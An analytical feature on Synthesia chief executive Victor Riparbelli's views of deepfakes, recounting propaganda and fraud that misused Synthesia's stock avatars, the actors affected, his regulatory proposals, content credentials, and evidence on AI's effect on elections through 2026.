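# Victor Riparbelli on deepfakes, disinformation and elections

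## Synthesia's avatars and their use in political propaganda

Victor Riparbelli is the co-founder and chief executive of Synthesia, a London company founded in 2017 whose software turns a typed script into a video of a lifelike presenter speaking it. He accepts that bad actors will use technology like his, but he sees deepfakes as a new form of old deceptions and expects people to adapt to them. In late 2022 and early 2023, propagandists on three continents passed off Synthesia's avatars as journalists and activists.

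Synthesia's avatars ordinarily appear in business videos. Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs and policy, lists staff training, corporate communications and customer support as the main uses. In TIME's *Victor Riparbelli* (2024), the correspondent Billy Perrigo called the business "deepfakes as a service", but the example Riparbelli gave him was a company that wants a quick video explaining an article in its help centre. A customer picks a face, a language and a tone, then pastes in the text. The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) put the company's output at about 10,000 videos a month, each ready within ten minutes, for clients that included the advertising group WPP and Britain's National Health Service.

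Some terms need defining because journalists and Synthesia use them differently. Synthetic media means images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI, including both training videos and forged speeches. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislative assembly, was the victim of one during her 2022 election campaign. Riparbelli uses the word only for malicious impersonation. He is more relaxed about the names for his own product. In the TED interview *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate*, he treated AI clones, AI avatars and AI humans as roughly the same thing. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people, and it does not have to involve AI.

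### Stock and custom avatars

A custom avatar is an AI presenter modelled on a specific person. Synthesia makes one only after checking that person's identity and consent. According to TIME, users must upload a video of themselves reading a script. This check is meant to stop people from making an avatar of someone else, such as a politician.

A stock avatar is a ready-made presenter based on a paid, consenting actor, and many customers can use the same one. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how such firms record actors for half a day in front of a green screen, with a teleprompter, as they run through a range of emotions. Voica (2025), in *Synthesia launches talent experience program*, explains that the actors license their likeness for three years in return for a flat fee. Synthesia's library held more than 230 avatars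 by then. An actor who signs such a licence agrees to scripts that nobody has written yet, and only the company's moderation can prevent the actor's face from being used with an objectionable one.

The identity check therefore does not prevent the misuse described below, which relied on stock avatars. These avatars can deceive viewers without resembling anyone famous. A viewer who sees a stranger in a suit at a news desk rarely asks who he is, and assumes that a broadcaster employs him, that an editor approved the script, and that the outlet exists. An unknown face works better than a celebrity's because nobody can say that the real person never gave the broadcast.

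Whether such a clip is a deepfake depends on the definition. It shows a real person, the actor, saying words he never said, and reporters have used the term freely. Riparbelli's narrower definition would probably exclude it, because the clip is not meant to impersonate any particular individual.

### Wolf News, late 2022

Graphika, a company that maps online networks, published the first detailed investigation of such a case. Its analysts were following Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese political spam operation they had exposed several times since 2019, and found it promoting two videos from an outlet called Wolf News. One accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence. The other stressed that the world's economic recovery needed cooperation between China and the United States.

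Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* explains how the analysts identified the two anchors. They first took them for paid actors, a reasonable guess since in 2021 they had studied an unconnected operation in Pakistan that hired commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. A reverse image search then turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the male anchor says, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." Both faces were in Synthesia's online catalogue, under the names Anna and Jason.

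None of the Wolf News videos that Graphika found had passed 300 views. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and the operation relied on fake accounts to promote the videos. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* describes largely monotonous speech, stilted faces and eyes that blinked too slowly. Graphika still thought the case worth a report because its analysts had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of fictitious people generated by AI. In Graphika's assessment, the operators gained mostly speed and low cost, with subscriptions starting at $30 a month.

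Synthesia said on its website at the time that it would not offer its software for public use, would screen all content internally, and did not tolerate political content. The Wolf News scripts still got through the screening. Synthesia banned the account behind them, according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023). Riparbelli said the videos had violated the company's terms of service, and he called on policymakers to set rules for such material. He also said, when shown one of the clips, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation."

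The scripts partly support Riparbelli's remark, though it can sound like an excuse. An opinion about American gun policy isn't false in the way a wrong polling date is, and a moderator who reads only the text has little to object to. The invented newsroom made the videos deceptive. A moderator who saw the finished video would have seen a news anchor and the logo of an outlet nobody had heard of, so the problem was less hopeless than the remark suggests.

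### Burkina Faso, January 2023

The next set of clips supported the military junta in Burkina Faso, whose leader, Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a 2022 coup. ADF's *Concern Grows as Deepfakes Spread Misinformation* (2023) describes two videos. In the first, a woman who introduces herself as Alisha, a Pan-Africanist, asks people to support "the authorities of the transition". In the second, four more figures deliver the same message. Their lips move out of time with the words, and they mispronounce "Burkina Faso".

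The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reports that Synthesia confirmed its technology had produced the videos. The company banned the account but, as Semafor noted, did not disclose who held it, and Graphika could not identify the makers. The size of the audience is also unknown. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1091* says the clips spread on WhatsApp as well as on social media, and private messages have no public view count.

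Voica later gave a fuller explanation than the company had in 2023. He told AFP that a few videos had slipped through partly because of a gap in enforcement around content that was "factually accurate but polarising" and around exaggerated claims or propaganda. The Alisha clip fits this description well, because her script is an appeal that contains almost no checkable claims beyond her name and convictions.

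The Irish Times, in an article from the Financial Times, also reported political disinformation made with Synthesia in Mali in January 2023. It did not say what the videos claimed, who made them or how many people watched them. Mali borders Burkina Faso and the month is the same, so the report may refer to the clips just described.

### Venezuela, February and March 2023

The Venezuelan videos reached far more people. They appeared in February 2023 under the name House of News, a supposed media organisation whose presenters spoke English with American accents. One avatar, Noah, talked about crowded beaches over the Carnival holidays and suggested that reports of widespread poverty were exaggerated. Another, Darren, praised the revenue from a baseball tournament. A third, Emma, presented a report implicating the opposition's former interim government in the alleged mismanagement of $152 million,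 and ended by saying that Venezuelans did not feel there was any opposition.

Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) reports that two of the clips ran as advertisements on YouTube, went viral on TikTok and then played on VTV, the state television channel. Semafor, citing El País, adds that state television showed them as if they came from real American news channels. A VTV presenter claimed that people in the United States were discussing the baseball figures, although AFP pointed out that no official figures existed. The Irish Times put the YouTube audience in the hundreds of thousands, and Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) gives a total of nearly 716,000 views.

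Nobody has publicly established who ordered the videos, but President Nicolás Maduro's state broadcaster spread them. Maduro bristled at the suggestion that his government was behind them. "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," he said, and then did an impression of a robot.

Synthesia told the Financial Times that it banned the client as soon as an employee came across the video on Twitter. In The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), AFP reports that Synthesia also alerted YouTube, which removed the channel's content; YouTube suspended five accounts in all. Synthesia also tightened its rules, including by banning news-style videos.

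Observers disagree about how much the campaign achieved. María Virginia Marín, who heads ProBox, a Venezuelan group that tracks misinformation, thought the format could be very persuasive because a reporter speaking English in what looks like international media can make viewers wonder whether the prosperity exists somewhere out of their sight. Nisos' *AI-Generated Venezuelan Disinformation Network*, an analysis of the accounts around the channel, concluded that the effort had no significant influence. Misbar thought the odd grammar and lagging speech revealed that the presenters were avatars. The view count does not show how many people were persuaded, since it probably includes many who saw the clip as a YouTube advertisement, and viewers did not necessarily believe it.

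House of News and Wolf News used Synthesia's avatars within a few months of each other, and both produced stiff, unconvincing videos. Better AI therefore does not explain why House of News got hundreds of thousands of views in total while Wolf News got fewer than 300 per clip. House of News had paid advertising and a state broadcaster, while Wolf News had fake accounts that few people followed.

### A fake chief executive, April 2023

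The last case used the same trick for fraud rather than politics. On 19 April 2023 the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation ordered five entities to stop selling investments that supposedly used AI to trade cryptocurrency. One of them, Maxpread Technologies, promised returns of at least 0.6 per cent a day, which if compounded would multiply a stake almost ninefold in a year. The department's *DFPI Launches Sweep of Investment Fraud Claiming Ties to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that Maxpread paid supposed profits out of other investors' money and tried to mislead people about its chief executive with an AI-generated avatar reading a script.

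The announcement does not name the software. The link to Synthesia comes from CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency data site and a weaker source than the announcement. It reports that the regulator traced "Michael Vanes", the chief executive in a YouTube video of 8 April, to a Synthesia avatar called Gary. It is not clear how many investors watched him or what Synthesia did about the account.

Harvest Keeper, another firm in the same sweep, also had a fictitious chief executive and hired a human actor to play him. This case and the script readers in Pakistan are decent evidence for Riparbelli's view that the deception is old. The avatar made it cheaper and removed the need for an accomplice.

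These cases are a tiny share of the 10,000 videos a month that Synthesia's customers were making, but they are only the ones that somebody traced. Graphika came across Wolf News because it was already tracking Spamouflage, and Synthesia learned of the Venezuelan video from Twitter, so the true number could well be higher.

### The actors

The clips' small audiences were little comfort to the people whose faces appeared in them. The Guardian published interviews with several of these people in October 2024. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* reports that Mark Torres, a creative director in London, said after first seeing one of the clips that he had never felt "so violated and vulnerable" and feared that people would connect him with a coup in a country he had not known existed. Futurism's summary of the investigation also lists Russia among the states whose associates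 used the avatars, but does not describe a Russian clip.

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, was the face of one of the Venezuelan videos. He had taken the job at the height of the pandemic, when acting work had dried up and he had bills to pay. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political* quotes him telling the trade publication Deadline that he had become "literally the face of fake news". He told the Guardian that the episode had damaged his mental health and that he might have lost clients because of it. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* reproduces a statement he made through Equity, the performers' union, calling for "cast iron safeguards" across the industry.

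Connor Yeates, an actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600. He later discovered that someone had used his image to promote Traoré. AFP dates this to 2022, slightly earlier than other outlets date the Burkina Faso clips.

Futurism interpreted Synthesia's response to mean that the company considers itself protected by the fine print. The spokesperson told the Guardian, in milder terms, that the company explains its terms and safeguards to actors at the start, and that its systems "may not be perfect" but its founders are committed to improving them. That left open whether the company owed the actors anything. Voica partly addressed this in March 2025 by announcing a pool of company shares worth $1 million for selected actors whose avatars have proved popular with customers or have featured in Synthesia's marketing. The pool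 therefore rewards success and does not compensate for misuse.

Voica also writes that actors may opt out at any time, after which Synthesia deletes their avatars from the platform. This prevents new videos but cannot remove clips already circulating on WhatsApp.

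## How Riparbelli judges the danger to elections, and where he sees the harm

Riparbelli expects more misuse of the kind that put Torres and Dewhirst into propaganda. "These technologies will be used by bad actors to do bad things, for sure," he said on 15 April 2024 on a London conference panel that Fortune (2024) recorded. Earlier that year, in Intercom's *The future of filmmaking* (2024), he called the worry about fakes "a very real fear" and predicted that the problem would get worse.

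Riparbelli treats the danger to elections as one form of misuse among several. His fullest statement is Synthesia's *On Regulation of Synthetic Media* (2023), an essay published under his name. It lists four kinds of bad intent, with "meddling in our democracy" last, after harassment, discrimination and fraud. The company's site dates the essay to 13 October 2023, but it may be older, since Riparbelli does not mention the propaganda videos that had embarrassed Synthesia earlier that year.

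Riparbelli thinks AI amplifies deceptions that already exist, and that laws and habits can catch up with it. Summarizing his position as "the election fears are overhyped" is an interpretation, and broader than what he claims. The closest wording is in *Deep fakes get respectable*, where Romanek (2019) wrote that Riparbelli thought the fears around deepfakes "mostly overblown", but this is the journalist's paraphrase and predates Synthesia's avatars. It was Perrigo, writing in TIME, and not Riparbelli, who remarked that political deepfakes in India and Slovakia had done less damage than some people anticipated.

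### Old deceptions and the Pelosi video

In the Synthesia essay, Riparbelli argues that impersonation did not begin with deepfakes, since people have faked letters and documents for centuries. His main political example is a video that makes Nancy Pelosi, the American Democratic politician, appear drunk. Its maker slowed down real footage with ordinary editing software. Other supposed deepfakes were made with traditional Hollywood visual effects. He then asks whether a photo counts as a deepfake if a phone has removed a bystander or a Snapchat filter has altered a face. A rule based on whether AI was used would cover the harmless photo edit but not the Pelosi video.

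He had already made a similar point in 2019, when he told Romanek that anyone can take a short segment of a video, change the context and make somebody seem racist. On this view, most online propaganda misuses real material, and its makers don't need to invent any.

He also warns in the essay that deepfakes could become a "redherring", meaning that alarm about one use of the technology might distract regulators from a much larger shift towards AI-generated content of every kind. He was not talking about elections, and in the same passage he calls deepfakes a real threat that is already causing harm.

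The Pelosi video shows that a damaging political fake needs no AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI adds little. Slowing down footage can make a politician seem impaired, but it cannot make her announce a policy or insult a group of voters. *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content* (Sloan, 2024) describes a viral audio clip from November 2023 that impersonated the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, criticising pro-Palestine marches. To make the clip with editing software alone, a forger would have needed recordings of Khan saying something close to those words. An impressionist could have made it, which is Riparbelli's point about old deceptions, but voice-cloning software is easier to find than a good impressionist.

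Des Traynor, who interviewed Riparbelli for Intercom, said that sending a million emails is much easier than writing a million letters. Riparbelli in effect concedes this point about scale by using the word "amplify". The disagreement is then about how much amplification elections can withstand, which cannot be resolved by listing historical forgeries.

### The harms he stresses

Riparbelli is most definite about sexual deepfakes. "I would hope most people agree that non-consensual deepfakes, nobody wants that," he told TIME. In his essay he complained that sharing altered nude images of someone was not a crime in the UK, even though it was obviously done in bad faith. He noted that American victims of online harassment can go to court, but they need a lot of money and must endure a long, draining case.

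TIME reports that Synthesia lobbied the British government to ban both creating and sharing sexually explicit deepfakes. The Online Safety Act 2023 made sharing them without consent an offence in England and Wales from 31 January 2024. In April 2024 ministers announced a plan to criminalise creating them too, but their bill lapsed when the government called a general election, and Parliament did not make creation an offence until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. TIME conflates the two offences when it says that a law banning both came into effect in April 2024. It is unclear how much Synthesia's lobbying contributed to these changes.

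The company's policy staff seem to share this priority. A Fortune commentary (2024) by an AI company's head of corporate affairs, who is probably Voica, describes work with #MyImageMyChoice, a campaign against non-consensual AI images. It also quotes a woman named Loiek, whose image was manipulated to show her making statements she would never condone. She called this a violation of her personal autonomy. Synthesia's actors made a similar complaint, although they had signed contracts.

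Fraud is the other harm he returns to. On the Fortune panel he said it is hard to catch, and gave cryptocurrency as an example. One customer may be describing an interesting invention, while another is promising viewers that they will be rich in ten days. He said hate speech and violence are easier to catch because most people agree on what they are.

Sexual deepfakes differ from political ones in a way that justifies ranking them separately, though Riparbelli does not spell this out. A forged speech works only if some voters believe it, so a more sceptical public would weaken its effect. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Public education therefore does little for the victim, who needs legal action or intervention by a platform. The categories overlap, since someone can make a sexual deepfake of a candidate to drive her out of a campaign.

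His ranking also suits his business. Synthesia checks the identity of anyone who wants a custom avatar, so a ban on sexual deepfakes hardly affects it, whereas a strict law on political synthetic media might drive away customers. He has long wanted people to pay more attention to the commercial uses. In November 2022 he told VentureBeat that "the lens has been very narrow on all the bad things" the technology could do. In Samsung Next's *The future of video synthesis*, an undated interview, he recalled that when he first saw the research behind the company, everyone else saw fake news and danger, while he saw those and also "a good idea disguised as a bad idea". His commercial interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to seek evidence for it from people who don't sell avatars.

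### Punishing intent

Riparbelli argues that because the offences are old, legislators should update the laws against them rather than regulate the algorithms. He recommends that the law focus on intent, with harsher penalties where the offender used advanced AI manipulation, and compares this to how hate motivation increases the penalty for an existing crime. He also wants companies to take reasonable steps against misuse, such as moderating content and verifying identities.

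In the Intercom interview, Riparbelli described himself as pro-regulation. He feared a race to the bottom because, he said, having no content moderation was "a fantastic growth strategy". But he objects to rules that single out a technique. Some European proposals, as he read them, would have made a deepfake illegal if its maker used AI but legal if its maker used visual effects without machine learning. He also dismissed an American executive order that set obligations by model size, because he thought that within six months someone could train a model a tenth as large and twice as powerful.

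By August 2024 he was blunter, dismissing the EU's politicians in UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU's AI 'mistakes'* (2024) as people "who don't know what they're talking about". At a London dinner that TIME held the same year, he was more diplomatic and asked regulators to start from "the things we don't want to happen".

Riparbelli's proposal is in tension with his view that nobody can draw a clean line between AI-generated content and the rest, since a court would have to draw that line to impose his harsher penalty. The person who slowed down the Pelosi footage would presumably get the ordinary sentence, while someone who produced the same effect with AI would get the heavier one for an identical deception. He criticises the same anomaly in the European proposals, where it arises from the definition of the offence. The problem remains in sentencing but matters less there, because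 judges already weigh aggravating factors case by case.

Judging content by its intent also helps least in elections. Fraud has a victim who has lost money and an offender who has gained it, whereas "meddling in our democracy" could describe anything from a forged confession to an unfair advertisement. During questions on the Fortune panel, a journalist from the Times pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had investigated the Khan clip and concluded that they could not act. Riparbelli replied that malicious impersonation by deepfake should be covered by law and perhaps punished more severely, but that it was very difficult to say where to draw the lines. The case supports his view that existing law has gaps, but it counts against his more reassuring remark in the essay that most countries already have legal frameworks for these problems.

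Enforcement is also difficult. The client behind House of News remains unidentified, and prosecutors cannot prove a person's intent without finding that person. Even a successful prosecution would normally come after the vote.

### Open-source tools and Synthesia's own record

In the Synthesia essay, Riparbelli writes that almost all misuse of deepfake technology comes from open-source projects such as DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program, rather than companies like his. He considers these projects almost impossible to regulate. Most of the large commercial platforms, he writes, moderate their content or tightly restrict what a user can do.

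He gives no figures for this. It is plausible for deepfakes as a whole, since Heikkilä (2024) notes in *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me* that studies have found the vast majority of those online are non-consensual sexual content, which Synthesia's checks exclude. It is less plausible for political propaganda, because the makers of Wolf News, the Burkina Faso clips and House of News all used Synthesia, a commercial product with moderation and a ban on political content.

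Riparbelli could reply that those clips were never deepfakes in his narrow sense. That would make his claim defensible but much less useful to someone worried about elections, because it would exclude videos that a state broadcaster aired. His response at the time was better than the essay's argument. According to Popular Science, he told the New York Times that Synthesia took full responsibility for the Wolf News lapse. The company had four people monitoring for violations at that point.

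Other commercial tools have weaknesses too. VentureBeat reports that Joanna Stern, a Wall Street Journal columnist, cloned her own voice to test software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. The clone did not deceive her family, but it got past her credit card provider's voice recognition system. Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive of ElevenLabs, was on the Fortune panel with Riparbelli and was less inclined to blame free software alone. He expected bad actors to abuse both open-source and commercial models.

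### Learning to distrust video

Much of Riparbelli's optimism comes from his expectation that viewers will become more suspicious of video. He told TED in December 2024 that people have learned not to believe a sentence merely because it is on the internet. Someone who reads a random account's tweet announcing a world war will look for another source. People still trust video more, because they assume that if a camera recorded something, it happened. He expects, and welcomes, a change in which viewers presume that everything online is fiction and "work backwards from that", asking who made a clip, when, and whether the source is reputable.

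He expects people to learn what the technology can do partly by playing with the tools. In his essay he argues that everyone who makes a Synthesia video or a face-swap meme learns this, and so do the people they share it with. The argument suits his company, which sells such videos, but it has some merit.

Riparbelli cites Photoshop as a precedent. He told Intercom that after 15 or 20 years of doctored photographs, most people are wary of an image that seems too good to be true. He also admitted that faked images remain a big problem and that not everyone can spot them. Asking whether something seems too good to be true is a weak test in elections, because a partisan may find a fake video of a hated candidate saying something hateful entirely believable.

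Looking more closely at a video will not help people much in spotting a fake. In the Samsung Next interview, Riparbelli said that about 80 per cent of people in focus groups run by Synthesia and its customers could not tell that they were watching a synthetic video until someone told them. The figure comes from the company and concerned bland corporate clips. Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection software, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes had become good enough to evade his own tools. This strengthens the case for Riparbelli's recommendation to check a video's source instead of its pixels.

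General disbelief also helps dishonest politicians, however. The existence of convincing fakes lets a person dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Heikkilä raised this in MIT Technology Review after visiting Synthesia in April 2024. Claire Leibowicz, who heads work on media integrity at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, told her that growing awareness of fakes would make it easier to "plausibly deny and cast doubt on real material", in courts and financial services as well as in the news.

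In the International Bar Association's *Synthetic media*, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at WilmerHale, says that courts had worried about fake evidence but that he had seen only people claiming that real images were false. Some defendants in the cases over the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 tried this argument, without success. Their failure is mildly reassuring, but a voter who hears a leaked tape two days before polling can't call witnesses or spend months examining the recording, as a court can.

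Riparbelli advises viewers to check who published a clip and to presume that everything is fiction. Checking makes a viewer better at separating true from false, but the presumption helps only if it leads the viewer to check. Farid estimates, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. If he is roughly right, someone who disbelieves all of it will be wrong about as often as someone who believes all of it. Most people do not thoroughly research what they watch, as Riparbelli told Romanek in 2019, so the presumption may spread without the checking.

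Riparbelli admitted to Heikkilä that AI-generated content would probably cause trouble in the short term, because people still tend to trust images and videos. That period may include several rounds of elections.

### How content credentials work, and where they fail

Riparbelli's technical remedy is to automate the checking. Synthesia works with Adobe and other companies on C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The standard attaches content credentials to a media file, which are signed data recording the file's origin and edits.

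A camera or program that supports the standard writes a short record of facts such as the software used and the edits made. It then computes a hash of the image or video, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record. Finally, it signs the record with a private cryptographic key, which a certificate links to a known company or publisher. A viewer's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If both match, nobody has changed the file since it was signed. If an editor crops the clip in a compatible program, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file keeps a history of its edits.

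The system Riparbelli described to TED is more ambitious than C2PA. He imagined YouTube comparing each upload against a database of all the world's content, perhaps on a blockchain. C2PA doesn't require a database like that or a blockchain, because the record normally travels with the file. His system resembles one he described to Romanek in 2019, which would recognise 30 seconds of BBC footage inside another video and link to the full original, much as YouTube already recognises songs. That tool would have been useful against the slowed-down Pelosi clip.

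Credentials attached to a file are easy to lose. Many platforms strip them when a user uploads a video, and a screen recording creates a new file without them. Publishers can add an invisible watermark, or store a fingerprint that helps software find the missing record, but both work only if a platform checks for them. Viewers of Venezuelan state television would not have seen a credential in any case.

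A valid signature also doesn't show that the script is true. The House of News videos could have carried valid credentials identifying them as Synthesia productions. Those would have revealed that the presenters were avatars, which is useful, but not whether the claims about Venezuela's economy were true. A forger using open-source software can also leave a video unsigned.

Riparbelli replies that once most content is verified, unverified content will stand out. This depends on very wide adoption, and in April 2024 Heikkilä described the industry's provenance efforts as still in their early stages. Even with wide adoption, some genuine material would remain unsigned, including video from old phones and from witnesses who need to hide their identity.

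Staniszewski suggested on the Fortune panel that Khan or any other candidate could mark a genuine message as his own. This would help voters recognise official statements, but a candidate would not mark a recording that embarrassed him. A real leak and a forged one would therefore both lack his mark, and he could deny either.

### Politicians who use the tools themselves

Riparbelli's most confident forecast is about politicians using AI to deliver their own speeches in languages they do not speak. Jeremy Kahn, the moderator of the Fortune panel, asked him about politicians who had done this, which some people thought a legitimate way to reach an audience and others thought a red flag. Riparbelli answered that "in five years' time, something like that," nobody would be talking about it and everyone would be doing it. He compared it to a politician using a ghostwriter for an article in Fortune.

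The forecast therefore covers synthetic media that a politician has approved, and is not a prediction that worries about malicious deepfakes will be over by 2029. The ghostwriter comparison is fair for authorship but less convincing for language. A voter who hears a candidate speak fluent Hindi may reasonably infer some connection with Hindi speakers, while a ghostwritten article creates no such impression. A label on the video would solve most of this problem.

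His predictions about timing also call for some caution. In 2019 he told Romanek that within two to four years "we'll all have our own avatars". In early 2024 he said thousands of Synthesia customers had one.

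## What elections since 2024 show about his judgement

Recent elections partly test Riparbelli's view that AI amplifies old deceptions and that people will adapt. Testing it means asking separately whether deepfakes circulated, whether people believed them, and whether the deepfakes changed votes. The first question is the easiest to answer. Government Technology reports that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19. The researchers found no clear sign that results had departed from what the polls predicted.

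Polls are an imprecise way to answer the third question. If a fake clip reaches one voter in ten and makes one in a hundred of those switch sides, the targeted candidate loses 0.1 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect that loss, but it could decide a close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Researchers also lack a comparison group, because the people who see a political fake often already follow the accounts that share it. A finding of "no evidence" is therefore evidence against large effects, but it is little help in judging small ones in close races.

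### Slovakia, London and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied it was real, but the country was in its pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss election developments. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and commentators asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes.

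De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that reading reductive. Much of the speculation rested on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead, and De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters had refused to talk to pollsters. The clip also can't explain the gap between those polls and the result, because exit polls ask people how they have just voted and would already have included any votes it had changed.

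They mainly argue that Slovak voters were receptive long before the clip appeared. Only 18 per cent trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Trust in the media was at a historic low, and almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Websites and social media profiles had pushed pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010. More recently, 69 per cent of people had come to think that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment. The clip would have confirmed what many listeners already suspected.

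The clip therefore probably confirmed more opinions than it changed, but a fake might also work unusually well on a receptive public. De Nadal and Jančárik do not dismiss the danger, noting that prominent politicians shared the clip and that it appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram. Researchers struggle to measure reach on the messaging app, so nobody knows how many people heard the clip.

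The fake audio of Sadiq Khan in November 2023 had little to do with an election. The cloned voice disparaged Remembrance weekend and insisted that a pro-Palestinian march go ahead. Sloan got this backwards in describing the clip as criticism of pro-Palestine marches. Khan told the BBC that it had nearly caused serious disorder. London did not elect a mayor until the following May, when Khan won a third term. If the clip did damage, it was by raising tension in the streets that weekend, which can't be measured from the election result.

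In January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip the state's presidential primary and save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received it. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) puts the call among fakes that had "limited impact". The call probably did have little effect on the outcome, but it was meant to keep people at home, and a candidate with a large lead can lose thousands of votes without anyone noticing.

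The case also raises a problem for Riparbelli's proposal to punish intent. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression.

### Why Simon and Altay think the effect is overestimated

Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest case for calm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI makes it easier to produce a fake but not to get anyone to watch it, and that voters are already overwhelmed with messages during a campaign. Each Wolf News clip attracted fewer than 300 views, which fits this argument well. They also argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, since people who consume it tend to go looking for it and plenty was available before AI.

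The counts they collected from recent elections suggest that AI supplied only a small part of it.

| Place | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1 per cent |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9 per cent (deepfakes only) |
| United States, 2024 | Misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6 per cent |
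| Meta's platforms worldwide, 2024 | Fact-checked election misinformation | under 1 per cent |

In Britain's 2024 general election, researchers at the Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. This and the other counts measure items, not views, so a very popular fake counts the same as an obscure one. They also leave out any fake so convincing that nobody thought to check it, and Meta has an interest in a low number. Even so, the counts are all small, across different countries and methods.

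Simon and Altay's next reason is that high quality adds little to misinformation. Its makers have had Photoshop for decades and still mostly use real pictures out of context, or just lie, because that is good enough for an audience that wants to believe it. Riparbelli makes a similar point about the slowed-down Pelosi video, and Simon and Altay do not share his commercial interest in avatars.

They also argue that changing votes is hard by any method. A review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout. Personalising messages with AI does not seem to help much either. In experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's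 2023 language model, messages tailored to the reader were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones.

These experiments may tell us less about deepfakes. Viewers know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them and can discount it, whereas a fake recording is presented as evidence. A faked confession is more like a scandal than another ad. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, similarly said in Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) that deepfakes did not seem to have been "determinative" in any election he knew of.

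### Better video in 2025 and 2026

All of that evidence concerns older tools. Fakes from 2024 often had visible faults, such as hands with too many fingers, so later elections are a better test of whether realism matters.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It used the same trick as House of News, but imitated real journalists and a real channel. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes. The video did not decide the election, but it may have fooled some voters, and the same clip would be more worrying on the eve of a close vote.

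American campaigns used the technology more openly that autumn. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes an ad in which Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, attacked his rival Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes. Cuomo deleted the ad soon after posting it, and Mamdani won the election. In Utah, the lieutenant governor had to warn voters about an AI-generated image of election results that appeared before the polls closed.

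Campaigns used AI in ads on a much larger scale in the midterm elections of November 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent. The final sum was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That is still under 3 per cent of the $7 billion in total ad spending reported in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Not all of these ads were deepfakes, since the Wesleyan count includes any ad enhanced with AI. The count is also too low, because no federal rule makes campaigns disclose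 their use of AI, and 69 per cent of the ads in it carried no disclaimer.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. National Republicans made a deepfake of him, which their communications director defended as "James Talarico's own words" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Even if every word was his, he never gave the performance shown in the video. Other attack ads invented whole scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

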